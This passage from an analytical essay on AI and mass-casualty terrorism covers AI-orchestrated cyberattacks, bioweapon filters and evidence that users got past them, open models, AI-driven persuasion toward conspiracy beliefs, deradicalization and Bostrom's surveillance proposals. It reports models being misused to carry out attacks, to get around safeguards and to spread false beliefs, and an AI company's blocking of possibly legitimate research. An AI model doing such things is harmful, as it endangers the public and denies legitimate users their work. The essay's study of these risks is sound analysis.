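The clearest evidence comes from computer crime. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it believes the Chinese state sponsored, using its Claude model both to advise on cyberattacks and to carry them out. The group tried to break into about thirty targets worldwide and succeeded against some. Anthropic later studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk actors now differ from low-risk ones in how well they coordinate AI systems to do the work, not in technical skill. By September 2026, Anthropic (2026) was saying that AI's role in such operations had shifted "from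 assistant to orchestrator". The people behind these operations included politically motivated individuals as well as criminals and suspected state groups.

Fewer recruits would also mean fewer people who might betray a plot. If each person who knew about a plot had a one in ten chance of informing the police or wrecking it, a plot with a dozen members, about the size of Aum's inner circle, would survive 28 per cent of the time. A plot with three members would survive 73 per cent of the time. A group that used software in place of recruits would also have fewer members who might lose their nerve or want to leave, as some of Aum's did.

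Biology requires physical work, which makes it harder for AI to replace people. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* (October 2026) finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a weapons project on its own, bought biological materials or run unsupervised experiments to make a dangerous organism. According to the article, the danger is that agents can make planning, troubleshooting and coordination faster and cheaper for people who already intend harm.

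If plotters replace recruits with AI agents that run on a company's servers, the agents may refuse to help, and the company can read what the plotters ask for. This protection exists only while plotters depend on other people's systems.

### Models that refuse

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the values it wants Claude to have, absolutely prohibits a few things, including helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Because people can sometimes trick a model into breaking its rules, Anthropic has since mid-2025 also run a classifier, a separate filter that detects and blocks output related to biological weapons. Amodei says the filters account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some models. Some other companies use them too, but he notes that nothing requires a company to keep them. A company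 that dropped its filters would save money, and everyone else would bear the added risk.

The evidence on how well these measures work is mixed. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. But only 11 per cent of them used Claude Opus 4, the first model Anthropic released under its stricter protections, so the figure is a poor guide to later filters. Amodei says Anthropic's filters have generally held up well against sophisticated attempts to defeat them.

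Even if a filter caught every relevant request, the company would still have to judge what the person wanted it for. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Anthropic stopped scientists several times in 2026 from using its models for research that could have contributed to a weapon. The same work can lead to vaccines, and Anthropic chose to be cautious because it could not tell whether the research was legitimate. In one case, WDBO reports, the company's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for work that could have made a virus more harmful. These users were trained people, the group that the risk-chain model gives reason to worry about while the chain is still long, and some of them may have been doing useful medical research.

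On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced a stronger measure. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable ones, until it gets better at flagging misuse. Separately, it had put off the early training of its next model by at least six weeks. The release pause matters more for would-be attackers because it denies them access to the new models.

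Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough, and that outsiders cannot check its calendar. The company had also released new versions of its leading models only three weeks earlier. Amodei himself says the leading American companies are usually no more than a few months apart, so a pause at one of them delays the public's access to a given ability only until a rival releases something similar. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi, a widely read writer on AI, calls Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate and adds that by racing to build stronger systems the company leads others to race too.

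### When open models catch up

Refusals, filters and pauses protect models that stay on a company's servers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its numerical parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. The developer can't see how people use the copies or take them back, and users don't have to keep the safeguards. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

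If that lead also holds for dangerous skills, safeguards on the best models delay access to each new ability by about six to 12 months. Open models become dangerous once they reach the fixed level at which a novice or a graduate student could make a weapon with their help, even if the frontier has moved on to abilities that matter less for this purpose. Amodei thought in January 2026 that the leading models were probably approaching such a level. On his figures, open models would reach it between July 2026 and January 2027.

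That estimate could be too early. He said "approaching", and the laboratory trial suggests that models still fell short in 2025. A model that matches a rival's test scores may lag further behind on obscure practical knowledge. Developers of open models could also test for dangerous abilities and withhold the models that have them. The largest models need expensive computers, which most disturbed loners can't afford.

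A self-governing community could afford the computers to run its own models. By keeping safeguards on them, it could protect itself and its neighbours from a member who belonged to the apocalyptic residual. But if the community itself wanted destruction, it would leave those out, so model safeguards would do little to stop it.

### Defences outside the model

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that defences against misuse mostly belong downstream, at the points where an attacker would use what the model produces. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a salesman or a fraudster, but an email filter can block fraudulent messages whoever or whatever wrote them. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands for long, and would rather make society resilient.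 Their approach has the advantage of not depending on open models staying behind closed ones. In biology, the downstream defences include controls on laboratory materials, which a later section discusses, as well as early detection, vaccines and cleaner indoor air.

Defenders have AI too. In autumn 2026 the United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The startup Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection.

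Amodei supports such work but expects less of it than Narayanan and Kapoor do. He thinks attackers have the advantage in biology, because a disease spreads by itself, whereas people must organize very quickly to detect it, vaccinate against it and treat it. If an outbreak doubled every four days, cases would grow about 180-fold in a month, and each week of delay would more than triple them. Even if AI designed a vaccine in a day, people would still have to test, manufacture and administer it. Permanent protections, such as clean air in public buildings, avoid these delays because they are in place before anyone falls ill. He is more hopeful about computer security, where he thinks defenders could keep up with attackers if they invested enough. Cyberattacks are also much less likely to kill people on a large scale.

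In 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman judged existential terrorism extremely unlikely in the near to medium term, mainly because a direct attack would take expertise and resources far beyond those of a typical terrorist organization, even one with a state sponsor. They thought biological weapons were the only existing weapons that terrorists might plausibly make and use themselves on that scale, and they listed natural barriers that make it hard for any disease to kill everyone. Indirect routes, such as provoking a war between nuclear states, would depend on officials reacting in particular ways at a tense moment, although convincing fake recordings might make it easier to mislead them.

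The 2025 laboratory trial supports their verdict for novices. But they named AI among the advances that could lower the barriers considerably, and models have improved greatly since they wrote. Their verdict also concerns extinction or the global collapse of civilization, whereas an attack that killed 15 per cent of humanity would meet Bostrom's threshold for devastation even if civilization recovered. The barriers that stop a disease from killing everyone would not necessarily stop it from killing that many.

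## Could shaping values shrink the residual enough to matter?

Vaccines and clean air limit the damage that a would-be destroyer can do. Another approach, which Bostrom calls preference modification, is to change what people want so that fewer of them would choose mass destruction. He thinks that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent.

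### Why half the attackers may be almost as bad

Bostrom argues that halving the number of attackers would not roughly halve the danger, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. He treats each tenfold range of deaths per attacker, from a million up to everyone alive, as about equally likely (a log-uniform distribution).

Suppose that each attacker kills between 1 million and 8 billion people, that everyone willing to attack does so and succeeds, and that no two attacks kill the same people. If devastation means 1.2 billion deaths, or 15 per cent of humanity, then 1,200 attackers are enough to cause it even at 1 million deaths each. If one person in a million belongs to the residual, there are 8,000 attackers, and cutting their number to 4,000 would still leave enough to cause devastation.

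If there were only 100 attackers, each would have to kill 12 million people. The whole range spans 3.9 factors of ten, of which 1.08 are below 12 million, so 100 attackers would be too few in about 28 per cent of cases (1.08/3.9).

| Attackers | Deaths each must cause | Cases in which they are too few |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 150,000 | 0% |
| 4,000 | 300,000 | 0% |
| 1,200 | 1 million | 0% |
| 100 | 12 million | 28% |
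| 50 | 24 million | 35% |
| 10 | 120 million | 53% |
| 1 | 1.2 billion | 79% |

Below 1,200 attackers, each halving of their number lowers the chance of devastation by 7.7 percentage points (ln 2 / ln 8,000). Bostrom's estimate follows from this. A halving would lower the chance by 10 points if the range spanned a factor of 1,000, and by 5 points if it spanned a factor of a million. Persuading 99 per cent of the 8,000 to give up would leave 80, who would still be enough to cause devastation in about 70 per cent of cases.

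Assuming that every attack succeeds makes preference modification look worse than it is. If only one attempt in a hundred worked, 8,000 willing people would produce 80 successful attacks, and halving their number would help immediately, though by only 7.7 points.

### When one attack is enough

In that calculation, everyone attacks at about the same time. If instead a single attack would devastate civilization, and attacks come at random at a steady average rate of *r* a year, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − e^(−100*r*).

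At a rate of 0.1 a year, or one attack a decade, halving the rate lowers the risk over a century from 99.995 to 99.3 per cent. Survival becomes about 150 times as likely but remains very unlikely. The benefit is time to build defences, because the average wait for an attack grows from 10 years to 20. At a rate of 0.001, or one attack in a thousand years, halving the rate nearly halves the risk, from 9.5 to 4.9 per cent.

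The biology specialists cited earlier forecast about a 0.09 per cent chance a year of an engineered pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, close to the lower of these rates. If they are roughly right and deliberate attacks make up most of that risk, shaping values is worth much more than Bostrom suggests.

Someone who has no idea of the rate of attacks returns to Bostrom's answer. If that person gives equal probability to each factor of ten between one attack in 100,000 years and ten attacks a year, the average risk over a century is about 54 per cent, and halving every rate lowers it to about 49. Bostrom's pessimism therefore depends on how wide he takes the uncertainty to be. Having fewer would-be destroyers helps most in worlds that are already fairly safe, and least in worlds where an attack comes every few years.

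Bostrom allows an exception for the early years of a dangerous technology. At first, perhaps only biologists in one type of laboratory could use it, and closer screening of applicants could keep it from destructive people while governments prepare more lasting measures. He considers present screening weak because countries do not coordinate it, so a bad actor can look for a country with lax rules. It also focuses on access to materials, while he sees the danger increasingly in information and technology.

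He is also more hopeful about dangers from a handful of powerful states, because a more peaceful outlook in even a few of them could help a great deal. AI-empowered communities might resemble such states, and the fewer there are, the more each one's values matter. If only 20 communities had the laboratories to make a plague, and one of them wanted to, changing the minds of that community's leaders would remove the danger for now.

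### The Ye Wenjie effect

Shrinking the residual requires knowing what produces it. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant part of the residual, and calls this the Ye Wenjie effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye, an astrophysicist, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. The authorities brand her a traitor and send her to a labour brigade, and the army later recruits her to a secret radio base. When a message from another planet urges humanity to stay silent, she answers it, invites the aliens to invade, and kills her husband to keep the secret.

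Ćirković describes two ways totalitarianism could have this effect. Some people embrace its contempt for life, like the Spanish Falangists, whose motto was "Long live death!" Others are so disappointed by what they have seen that they come to despise humanity, as Ye does. Ćirković thinks the second group may be easier to win back, because their opposition to a totalitarian regime suggests a working moral sense.

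His remedy is to work against totalitarian movements and to deradicalize the people they have damaged. He doesn't expect to reduce the residual to zero, but he thinks that a smaller one would gain time and that even a Type-1 attack probably needs some minimum number of people working together. He prefers this remedy to mass surveillance, which he fears would radicalize more people.

The evidence for the effect is thin. Ćirković cites a novel but no data, and even in the novel, Ye's chief collaborator is an American billionaire radicalized by deep ecology. The real cases do not fit well either, since Aum Shinrikyo, RISE and the Palm Springs bomber all came from democracies. This may partly reflect where police and journalists publish what they find, and where people are free to organize. Ćirković counts totalitarian ideologies as well as regimes, so one could say that Aum's members lived under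 a small totalitarian government of their own. But a definition that wide makes the claim hard to test, because almost any group that plans mass killing would qualify.

Suppose he is right, and that totalitarianism accounts for half of the residual. Ending it everywhere would be one of the greatest political achievements in history, and people have other excellent reasons to want it, but as a way of preventing a Type-1 disaster, it would only halve the residual.

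### Moral enhancement

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu proposed something more radical, which was to change human dispositions by biological means. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, sets out the five steps of their 2008 argument before attacking it:

1. Causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress is making it possible for small groups, or even individuals, to harm millions.
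3. A population as large as ours is bound to include some people who want to, unless humanity is extensively morally enhanced.
4. Enhancement on that scale is not possible now and is unlikely to be possible soon.
5. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse, and making people cleverer adds to the danger until moral enhancement catches up.

The third step is the large-numbers argument for the residual. Persson and Savulescu concluded that governments should make moral enhancements compulsory if anyone developed safe and effective ones.

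Harris finds the first step "totally implausible". On a flight to Detroit in December 2009, passenger Jasper Schuringa overpowered a man trying to set off a bomb, and probably saved all 290 people on board in moments. Vaccination has saved far more. Persson and Savulescu, in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, answer that most drivers could plough into a crowd on any day of the year, but hardly anyone gets the chance to do what Schuringa did. The campaign that eradicated smallpox took ten years and had to cover every country, whereas people who released a modified strain at major airports could kill as many people as it saved, and much faster. Their argument is stronger, because an attacker can choose the time and place, while a rescuer needs somebody else's threat to avert.

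Harris's other objections are stronger. He thinks people can't be good unless they can also be bad, and he cites the line in Milton's *Paradise Lost* that we are "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Persson and Savulescu reply with a dilemma. If our choices are fully determined and we are free anyway, enhancement just changes what determines them, and an enhanced person is as free as a naturally virtuous one. If we are free only because our choices are not fully determined, then enhancement can't fully determine them either.

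Harris also doubts that any treatment could be selective enough. A drug that dampened aggression might leave a mother unable to defend her child. In Harris and Savulescu (2015), *A Debate about Moral Enhancement*, he worries that existing treatments would make people kinder to those nearby at the expense of those far away. He would rather improve reasoning and education, which he considers the only proven forms of moral enhancement. He credits them, along with law and public disapproval, with a dramatic decline in racism. Persson and Savulescu agree that education helps but point out that people often fail to do what they know to be right.

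Harris also accuses Persson and Savulescu of wanting to put cognitive enhancement on hold, which would lose lives that faster science could save. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, add that such a delay would hold up the search for moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu deny recommending a delay. They want both kinds of research at once, partly because finding a moral treatment in time may depend on faster science.

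It is still unclear whether moral enhancement would work on the people who matter here. Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. A school shooter who hates everyone might well be less dangerous with more of both. But the Palm Springs bomber was an efilist, part of a movement that wants to end life because life contains suffering, and more sympathy for those who suffer could make him more determined. Persson and Savulescu assume that human life is normally better than non-existence, and accept that where it is worse, killing someone would be a benefit. An efilist could reject the assumption and still accept the rest of this reasoning.

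In a later paper, *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), Persson and Savulescu say that sympathy is not enough and that people also need sound judgement about what is best overall. That is a sensible answer, but it brings them closer to Harris, because no drug is likely to correct a philosophical mistake.

Their argument also needs a treatment that reaches nearly everyone. When an audience member raised this in the debate, Savulescu conceded that enhancement would never be universal: "All you'll ever be able to do is change probabilities." He turned instead to political leaders, whose decisions affect many people. This resembles Bostrom's point about small sets of powerful actors, and treating leaders may be the best use of any treatment that is found. Persson and Savulescu admitted in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that the techniques "are not imminent". The examples Savulescu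 gave in the debate, such as Ritalin for children who can't control their impulses, are far from a treatment for people who want to destroy the world.

### Programmes for extremists

Governments already try to change the minds of violent extremists, mostly with counselling, religious instruction, job training and help for their families. Saudi Arabia runs one of the best-known programmes, and for some time the government reported almost no relapses. But in 2009 it published a list of 85 wanted militants, 11 of whom had come home from Guantánamo Bay and passed through the programme. The following year officials said about 25 of some 120 Guantánamo returnees had gone back to militancy.

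The evidence from Sri Lanka is better. Webber, Chernikova and colleagues (2018), in *Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists*, studied former members of the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group that the Sri Lankan army defeated in 2009. Detainees who went through a full rehabilitation programme became less extreme in their attitudes than those who received only a minimal version. But the Tigers had lost their war and their leaders, so the detainees had no movement to return to. A person whose cause still seems to be winning, or who never had a movement, may respond differently.

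Neither attitude studies nor official relapse figures show how many attacks a programme prevents, which is very hard to measure because attacks are so rare. If one participant in 1,000 would otherwise carry out an attack and a programme halved that rate, a trial would need about 47,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No deradicalization programme is anywhere near that size.

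### Southport and the search for an ideology

Britain's Prevent programme tries to reach people before they commit a crime. Teachers, police officers and others refer people who seem at risk of being drawn into terrorism. The more serious cases go to Channel, a scheme in which several agencies agree on support such as mentoring. In the year to March 2025, Prevent received 8,778 referrals and Channel took on 1,472 of them, according to official figures. More than half of the people referred had no identified ideology.

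On 29 July 2024, Axel Rudakubana, aged 17, killed three girls aged six, seven and nine at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England, and tried to murder eight other children and two adults. Prevent had received three referrals about him. The MJ, a magazine for local government, reports that the local team had concluded he was "not in danger of being radicalised". Its report draws on a review that counter-terrorism police and the Home Office commissioned after the attack. The review found that his obsession with extreme violence and the repeated referrals should have counted, even though he had no ideology.

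A public inquiry under Adrian Fulford, a retired judge, went further. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the inquiry listed many occasions when his parents or the authorities could have intervened, and concluded that the attack "could and should have been prevented". According to the Home Secretary's statement to Parliament, *The Southport Inquiry* (Home Office, 2026), police handling his Prevent referrals should have sent him to Channel. They didn't because he had no fixed ideology, but the guidance at the time did not justify that decision. They considered each referral separately when they should have seen a growing risk. Because he had an autism diagnosis, professionals also focused on his vulnerability and paid too little attention to the threat he posed to others.

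Prevent looked for a set of beliefs to change in Rudakubana and did not find one. That approach is seriously limited if PERIL is right that most nihilistic attackers want meaning, gratification and notoriety. Nobody tried Channel with Rudakubana, so the Southport case doesn't show whether it would have worked. Much of what the authorities could have done, such as acting when police found him with a knife in public, would have restrained him without changing what he wanted.

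In July 2026 the government accepted all of the inquiry's recommendations for central government (LBC, *Home Secretary vows to fix ‘fundamental failings’ found after Southport killings*). It also set up a taskforce to strengthen Prevent (Civil Service World, *Home Office creates cross-government taskforce to bolster Prevent programme*, 2026). Classifying people is still a problem. In October, councils were reported to want guidance on people prone to violence that doesn't force them to decide whether someone is a potential terrorist (Merrick, *Southport inquiry hears call for clearer council guidance*, 2026). A week later an education official told the inquiry that the present system was "not working" for schools (Lucas, *'Expanded' prevent system needed, says DfE boss*, 2026). The inquiry's second phase, which will consider reforms to Prevent, should report by May 2027 (The Justice Gap,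 *Calls for accountability following Southport Inquiry report*).

A wider programme would catch more people like Rudakubana, but also many more who would never hurt anyone. Suppose 10 of a year's 8,778 referrals concerned future killers, and an assessment flagged nine of them along with one in ten of the harmless people. It would flag about 886 people, about 99 per cent of them harmless. That may be acceptable if they are offered a mentor and some help at school, but it would be much harder to defend if they are forced into treatment.

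### Arguing with an AI

Harris thinks that prejudice usually rests on false beliefs and that reasoning is the best cure. Experiments with AI have since given that idea some support. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then exchanged three rounds of messages with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to argue against the theory. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was just as strong two months later. About a quarter stopped believing the theory. Belief also fell somewhat among people who considered the theory important to their view of the world.

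Two follow-ups in 2025 looked at why. *Just the facts*, by the same three researchers, varied the model's instructions and found that the effect largely vanished when the model had to argue without facts or evidence. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human*, by Boissin, Costello and colleagues, found that it made little difference whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. The effect seems to come mostly from the arguments themselves.

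Arguments can also strengthen false beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. The model raised belief when it argued for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when it argued against. A second, corrective conversation reversed the increase, and an instruction to use only accurate information made the model much worse at spreading false beliefs. An AI-empowered community with a destructive creed would have no reason to give that instruction, and its leaders could use similar conversations to recruit.

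It isn't clear how far these results extend to people who want mass destruction. Some omnicidal beliefs depend on facts. Aum's members had to accept Asahara's prophecies and his stories about foreign conspiracies, and a well-informed critic might have weakened those beliefs. But the belief that no amount of happiness can justify suffering is a value judgement, and facts alone can't refute it. Someone who wants revenge on the world may not be relying on any factual belief that a critic could correct.

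Suppose such conversations permanently converted a quarter of the residual, a generous assumption that roughly matches the share who stopped believing their conspiracy theory. That would leave 6,000 of the 8,000, which makes no difference in the log-uniform calculation. If attacks would otherwise come at a rate of 0.001 a year and one was enough, the risk over a century would fall from 9.5 to 7.2 per cent. That reduction would be well worth having, because AI conversations are cheap and could reach millions of people.

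### People who don't want to change

The volunteers in these experiments had agreed to a conversation. Channel also requires the person's consent, and people can fake cooperation. Ali Harbi Ali, who murdered the British MP David Amess in 2021, had been through Channel several years earlier. He said at his trial that he had known to nod and say yes so that the officials would leave him alone.

Persson and Savulescu saw this problem in 2008. In a passage quoted in the Prindle Institute's *Too Clever for Our Own Good*, they say moral enhancements should be obligatory because "those who should take them are least likely to be inclined to use them". Harris partly agrees. He told Savulescu that if a method were safe and effective, there might be good reasons to make it compulsory, as education is, but he objects that no such method exists.

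A state can order treatment for its own citizens, but a self-governing community that wants destruction won't order treatment for itself. Outsiders would have to gain control of the community before they could compel treatment, and by then they would already have contained it.

Education avoids part of the difficulty, because it reaches children before they have anything to hide. It also doesn't need to identify future killers, because a small change in the average can greatly reduce the number of extreme cases. Suppose that a disposition towards mass destruction follows a bell curve, and that the most extreme person in every million would act on it, which is about 8,000 people worldwide. If better upbringing moved the whole curve down by a fifth of a standard deviation, that number would fall by 63 per cent, to about 2,900. A shift of half a standard deviation would leave about 600.

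That result depends on the bell curve. If people join the residual because of psychosis, bereavement or a meeting with a recruiter, making the average person kinder might barely affect them. Rare, extreme behaviour often has its own causes, so the real benefit is probably smaller than these figures. Bostrom notes that if many people became slightly more benevolent, society might also become cooperative enough to support stronger governance, which he thinks offers better protection.

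### Would it cost the variety it is meant to protect?

A method that could reshape values everywhere would be dangerous if the wrong people controlled it, and it isn't obvious who should. Asked who should choose the values, Savulescu proposed promoting justice, tolerance, respect for human equality, altruism and a willingness to make small sacrifices for others. Few people would object to these, but Harris answered that we will never be sure we have the best values, so we must be able to revise them. MacAskill's fear of value lock-in is the same worry on a larger scale.

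The loss could be serious even if the people in charge meant well. Bailey and Nguyen cite the first abolitionists as an example of an unusual moral vision that proved right. Like religious zealots, the abolitionists had to hold on to a conviction that most people around them rejected. Harris argues that a moral life requires the same traits that lead to wickedness. A treatment that made people more agreeable might therefore reduce the number of both zealots and reformers.

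A much narrower intervention could preserve nearly every way of life. Savulescu and Persson imagine a "God Machine", a computer that monitors every mind and changes people's intentions, without their noticing, whenever they are about to commit an atrocity such as murder, torture or rape. It would leave people free to steal, cheat on their taxes and live more or less as they like. Persson and Savulescu (2016) don't expect anybody to build such a machine, and it wouldn't count as moral enhancement by their own definition, because it doesn't improve anyone's motives. They use it to argue that freedom to commit atrocities is worth very little.

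Even this machine locks in some values. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review the list of acts it prevents, but that the machine should stop members from ever removing the killing of innocent people. Harris has a more practical worry, that people whose thoughts the machine had changed could never find out what else it was changing, and he compares it to a censor. He also doubts that a machine with so much power would ever give it up.

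Existing methods of shaping values are safest when they target the willingness to kill, not the beliefs that sometimes go with it. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement is peaceful, and Rudakubana had no fixed ideology. A programme that treated strange beliefs as the danger would bother many peaceful people and still miss killers like him. But communities that agree on almost nothing else could all teach their children not to kill strangers.

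## Could policing contain the rest, and at what cost?

Education, treatment and persuasion would still leave some people who want mass destruction, and Bostrom holds that the threat of punishment would not stop those who accept their own ruin. Someone who expects to die in the attack has nothing more to lose by being identified afterwards. Punishment would also come too late to protect everyone else from a weapon that devastates civilization.

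Deterrence would still help a lot. An extortionist wants to live to spend the ransom, so the threat of prison could keep many potential city-bombers from trying. Some people who don't fear punishment may still care whether their attack would work. A negative utilitarian, for example, has reason to avoid a weapon that might leave survivors in misery, so good defences could discourage such a person more than prison would. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for the United States that covers prevention, detection, attribution, response and resilience. Attribution (working out who was responsible) might deter a government but would do little to deter a suicide attacker.

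Bostrom looks for an answer that would work whatever the weapon turned out to be, and rejects most of the obvious candidates. Secrecy fails because someone else can rediscover a dangerous idea. Controls on materials fail if the ingredients are as common as glass and metal. Asking scientists to be more careful does almost nothing to stop someone who intends harm. That leaves surveillance good enough for a state to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction.

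### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom uses the "High-tech Panopticon" to illustrate what very intensive surveillance could look like. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI classifies the wearer's activities from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station reviews the feed. The officer can question the wearer through the tag, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.

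People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation, while AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Encrypting messages would not keep them private, because the cameras would record what people typed. Bostrom deliberately chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other ways a government could use such a system.

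Bostrom calculates that continuous surveillance of the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. For 8 billion people that is about $1.1 trillion a year, or 1.6 cents per person per hour, which has to cover the device, data transmission, storage and analysis. The scheme would become affordable at that price, but nobody has offered to build it for that. Bostrom thinks it would then plausibly save money overall, because it would nearly eliminate many kinds of crime.

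Such a system would take many years to build, but a dangerous discovery might come with only hours or days of warning. Bostrom imagines a laboratory publishing a paper and a popular blogger explaining, a week later, how anybody could use the result to cause mass destruction. He therefore considers building the system in advance and keeping its full powers switched off until they are needed. The world could then police such a discovery without living under constant surveillance in the meantime, but it would also have what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", a complete apparatus of control that somebody might later switch on for other reasons.

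### A thousand innocent people for each plotter

A government might prefer something less intrusive, such as screening everyone once for dangerous people. Suppose there are 8,000 plotters among 8 billion people, and a test that catches 99 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would catch 7,920 plotters and miss 80. It would also flag about 8 million innocent people, so only about one in 1,000 of the people flagged would be a plotter.

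The test sounds accurate, but plotters are so rare that even a small error rate among everyone else swamps them. This is the base-rate problem, and making the test better at catching plotters does nothing to solve it. Only a lower rate of false alarms helps:

| Share of innocent people wrongly flagged | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 1,010 |
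| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 101 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 10 |

Bostrom guesses that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. The test in the example would imprison ten times as many innocent people per plotter, and even a test that met that limit would imprison about 800,000 of them. He doubts that people would support drastic measures without such clear evidence of the danger, so the policy would probably come only after the first disasters.

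The 80 missed plotters are just as serious a problem. By the previous section's calculation, 80 attackers would be enough to devastate civilization in about 70 per cent of cases. If a single attacker were enough, the test would have to catch about 99.999 per cent of plotters to bring the chance of missing anyone down to roughly 10 per cent, and no psychological test comes close to that rate.

Nobody could confirm that a test was that good, either. To be 95 per cent confident that it catches at least 99 per cent of plotters, researchers would have to try it on about 300 known plotters, and it would have to catch every one. Fewer than 300 people are known to have tried to end civilization, and they had very different motives. The rate of false alarms would be much easier to measure, because researchers could test ordinary volunteers.

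A second test would greatly reduce false alarms if its errors were independent of the first test's. Applied to the 8 million people already flagged, an equally accurate second test would still flag about 8,000 innocent people and 7,841 plotters. It would also miss another 79 plotters, nearly doubling the total missed to 159. In practice the errors would not be independent, because strange beliefs or violent jokes that alarmed one examiner would probably alarm the next.

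### Watching what people do

The Panopticon would look for preparations for an attack instead of signs of a dangerous character. That should make false alarms rarer, because millions of people are angry, lonely or fascinated by violence, but very few assemble the parts of a bomb. It also makes each false alarm less harmful. A hobbyist flagged by mistake would spend a few minutes explaining his project to an officer, rather than years in prison because of a test score.

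The errors would still add up, because the system would run every day. Suppose it wrongly flagged one person in 1,000 each day. Officers would have to review 8 million feeds daily, and at ten minutes each that would take about 167,000 officers working eight-hour shifts. The world could afford that. Each person would hear from an officer about once every three years on average, which most people might find tolerable if the officer were polite and the matter ended there.

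According to Bostrom, whether such surveillance could work depends on how long the preparations take, how easily an observer can see them, and whether they differ from activities that people want to allow. If watchers have a 1 per cent chance of noticing a plot on any given day, they will notice a year-long plot 97 per cent of the time but a one-day plot only 1 per cent of the time. If AI shortened the work from a year to a weekend, a possibility discussed in the section on AI, it would make the plot both easier to carry out and harder to notice.

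How easily police can tell preparations for an attack from innocent work depends on the technology. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to pass a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Biology is much harder to police this way because vaccine research uses the same equipment and techniques as making a biological weapon.

Police could also use screening to decide whom to watch. Bostrom suggests in a footnote that only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" might have to wear tags. If the 8 million innocent people in the example wore tags instead of going to prison, the injustice would be far smaller. At $140 a year each, their tags would cost about $1.1 billion a year. But the 80 plotters whom the test missed would go unwatched.

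### How plots come to light now

Existing police forces stop many attacks with far less information. Police or others stopped about half of the nihilistic plots and attacks that PERIL counted, but that probably isn't the chance of stopping a determined attacker. Researchers learn about nearly every attack that goes ahead, but some of the plots that police stopped would have come to nothing anyway, and others fell apart without anyone hearing of them. The figure also comes mostly from plots against schools, which take much less preparation than an attack with a weapon of mass destruction.

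Stopping half of all plots saves many lives when the average attack kills about two people. If a weapon let any one person kill millions, stopping half would amount to halving the number of attackers, which on Bostrom's reasoning would reduce the danger by only 5 or 10 per cent.

How plots come to light matters as much as their number. A 2021 US Secret Service study examined 67 disrupted plots against American schools. Friends, classmates and other peers most often noticed what the plotters were saying about an attack. Police can also disrupt a plot by accident. In 1990, for example, arrests for land fraud disrupted a plot by Aum Shinrikyo. But police later waited months to act on evidence of Aum's nerve gas, so better surveillance would not have been enough without the will to act on it.

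Bulk collection of data has a weaker record. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US government watchdog, reviewed the National Security Agency's collection of Americans' phone records. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. This suggests that data about everybody can be less useful than a tip from a worried friend. But phone records show only who called whom and when, so the finding does not prove that a system able to see and hear everything would fail.

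Friends may become less useful, however, if plotters replace recruits and expert advisers with AI, because fewer people would know enough to report them.

### What AI monitors can see

A plotter who uses a commercial AI system reveals the plot to the company that runs the system. Anthropic's bans for computer crime, described earlier, show that company monitoring can find people the police may never have heard of, but it misses anyone who runs an open-weight model at home.

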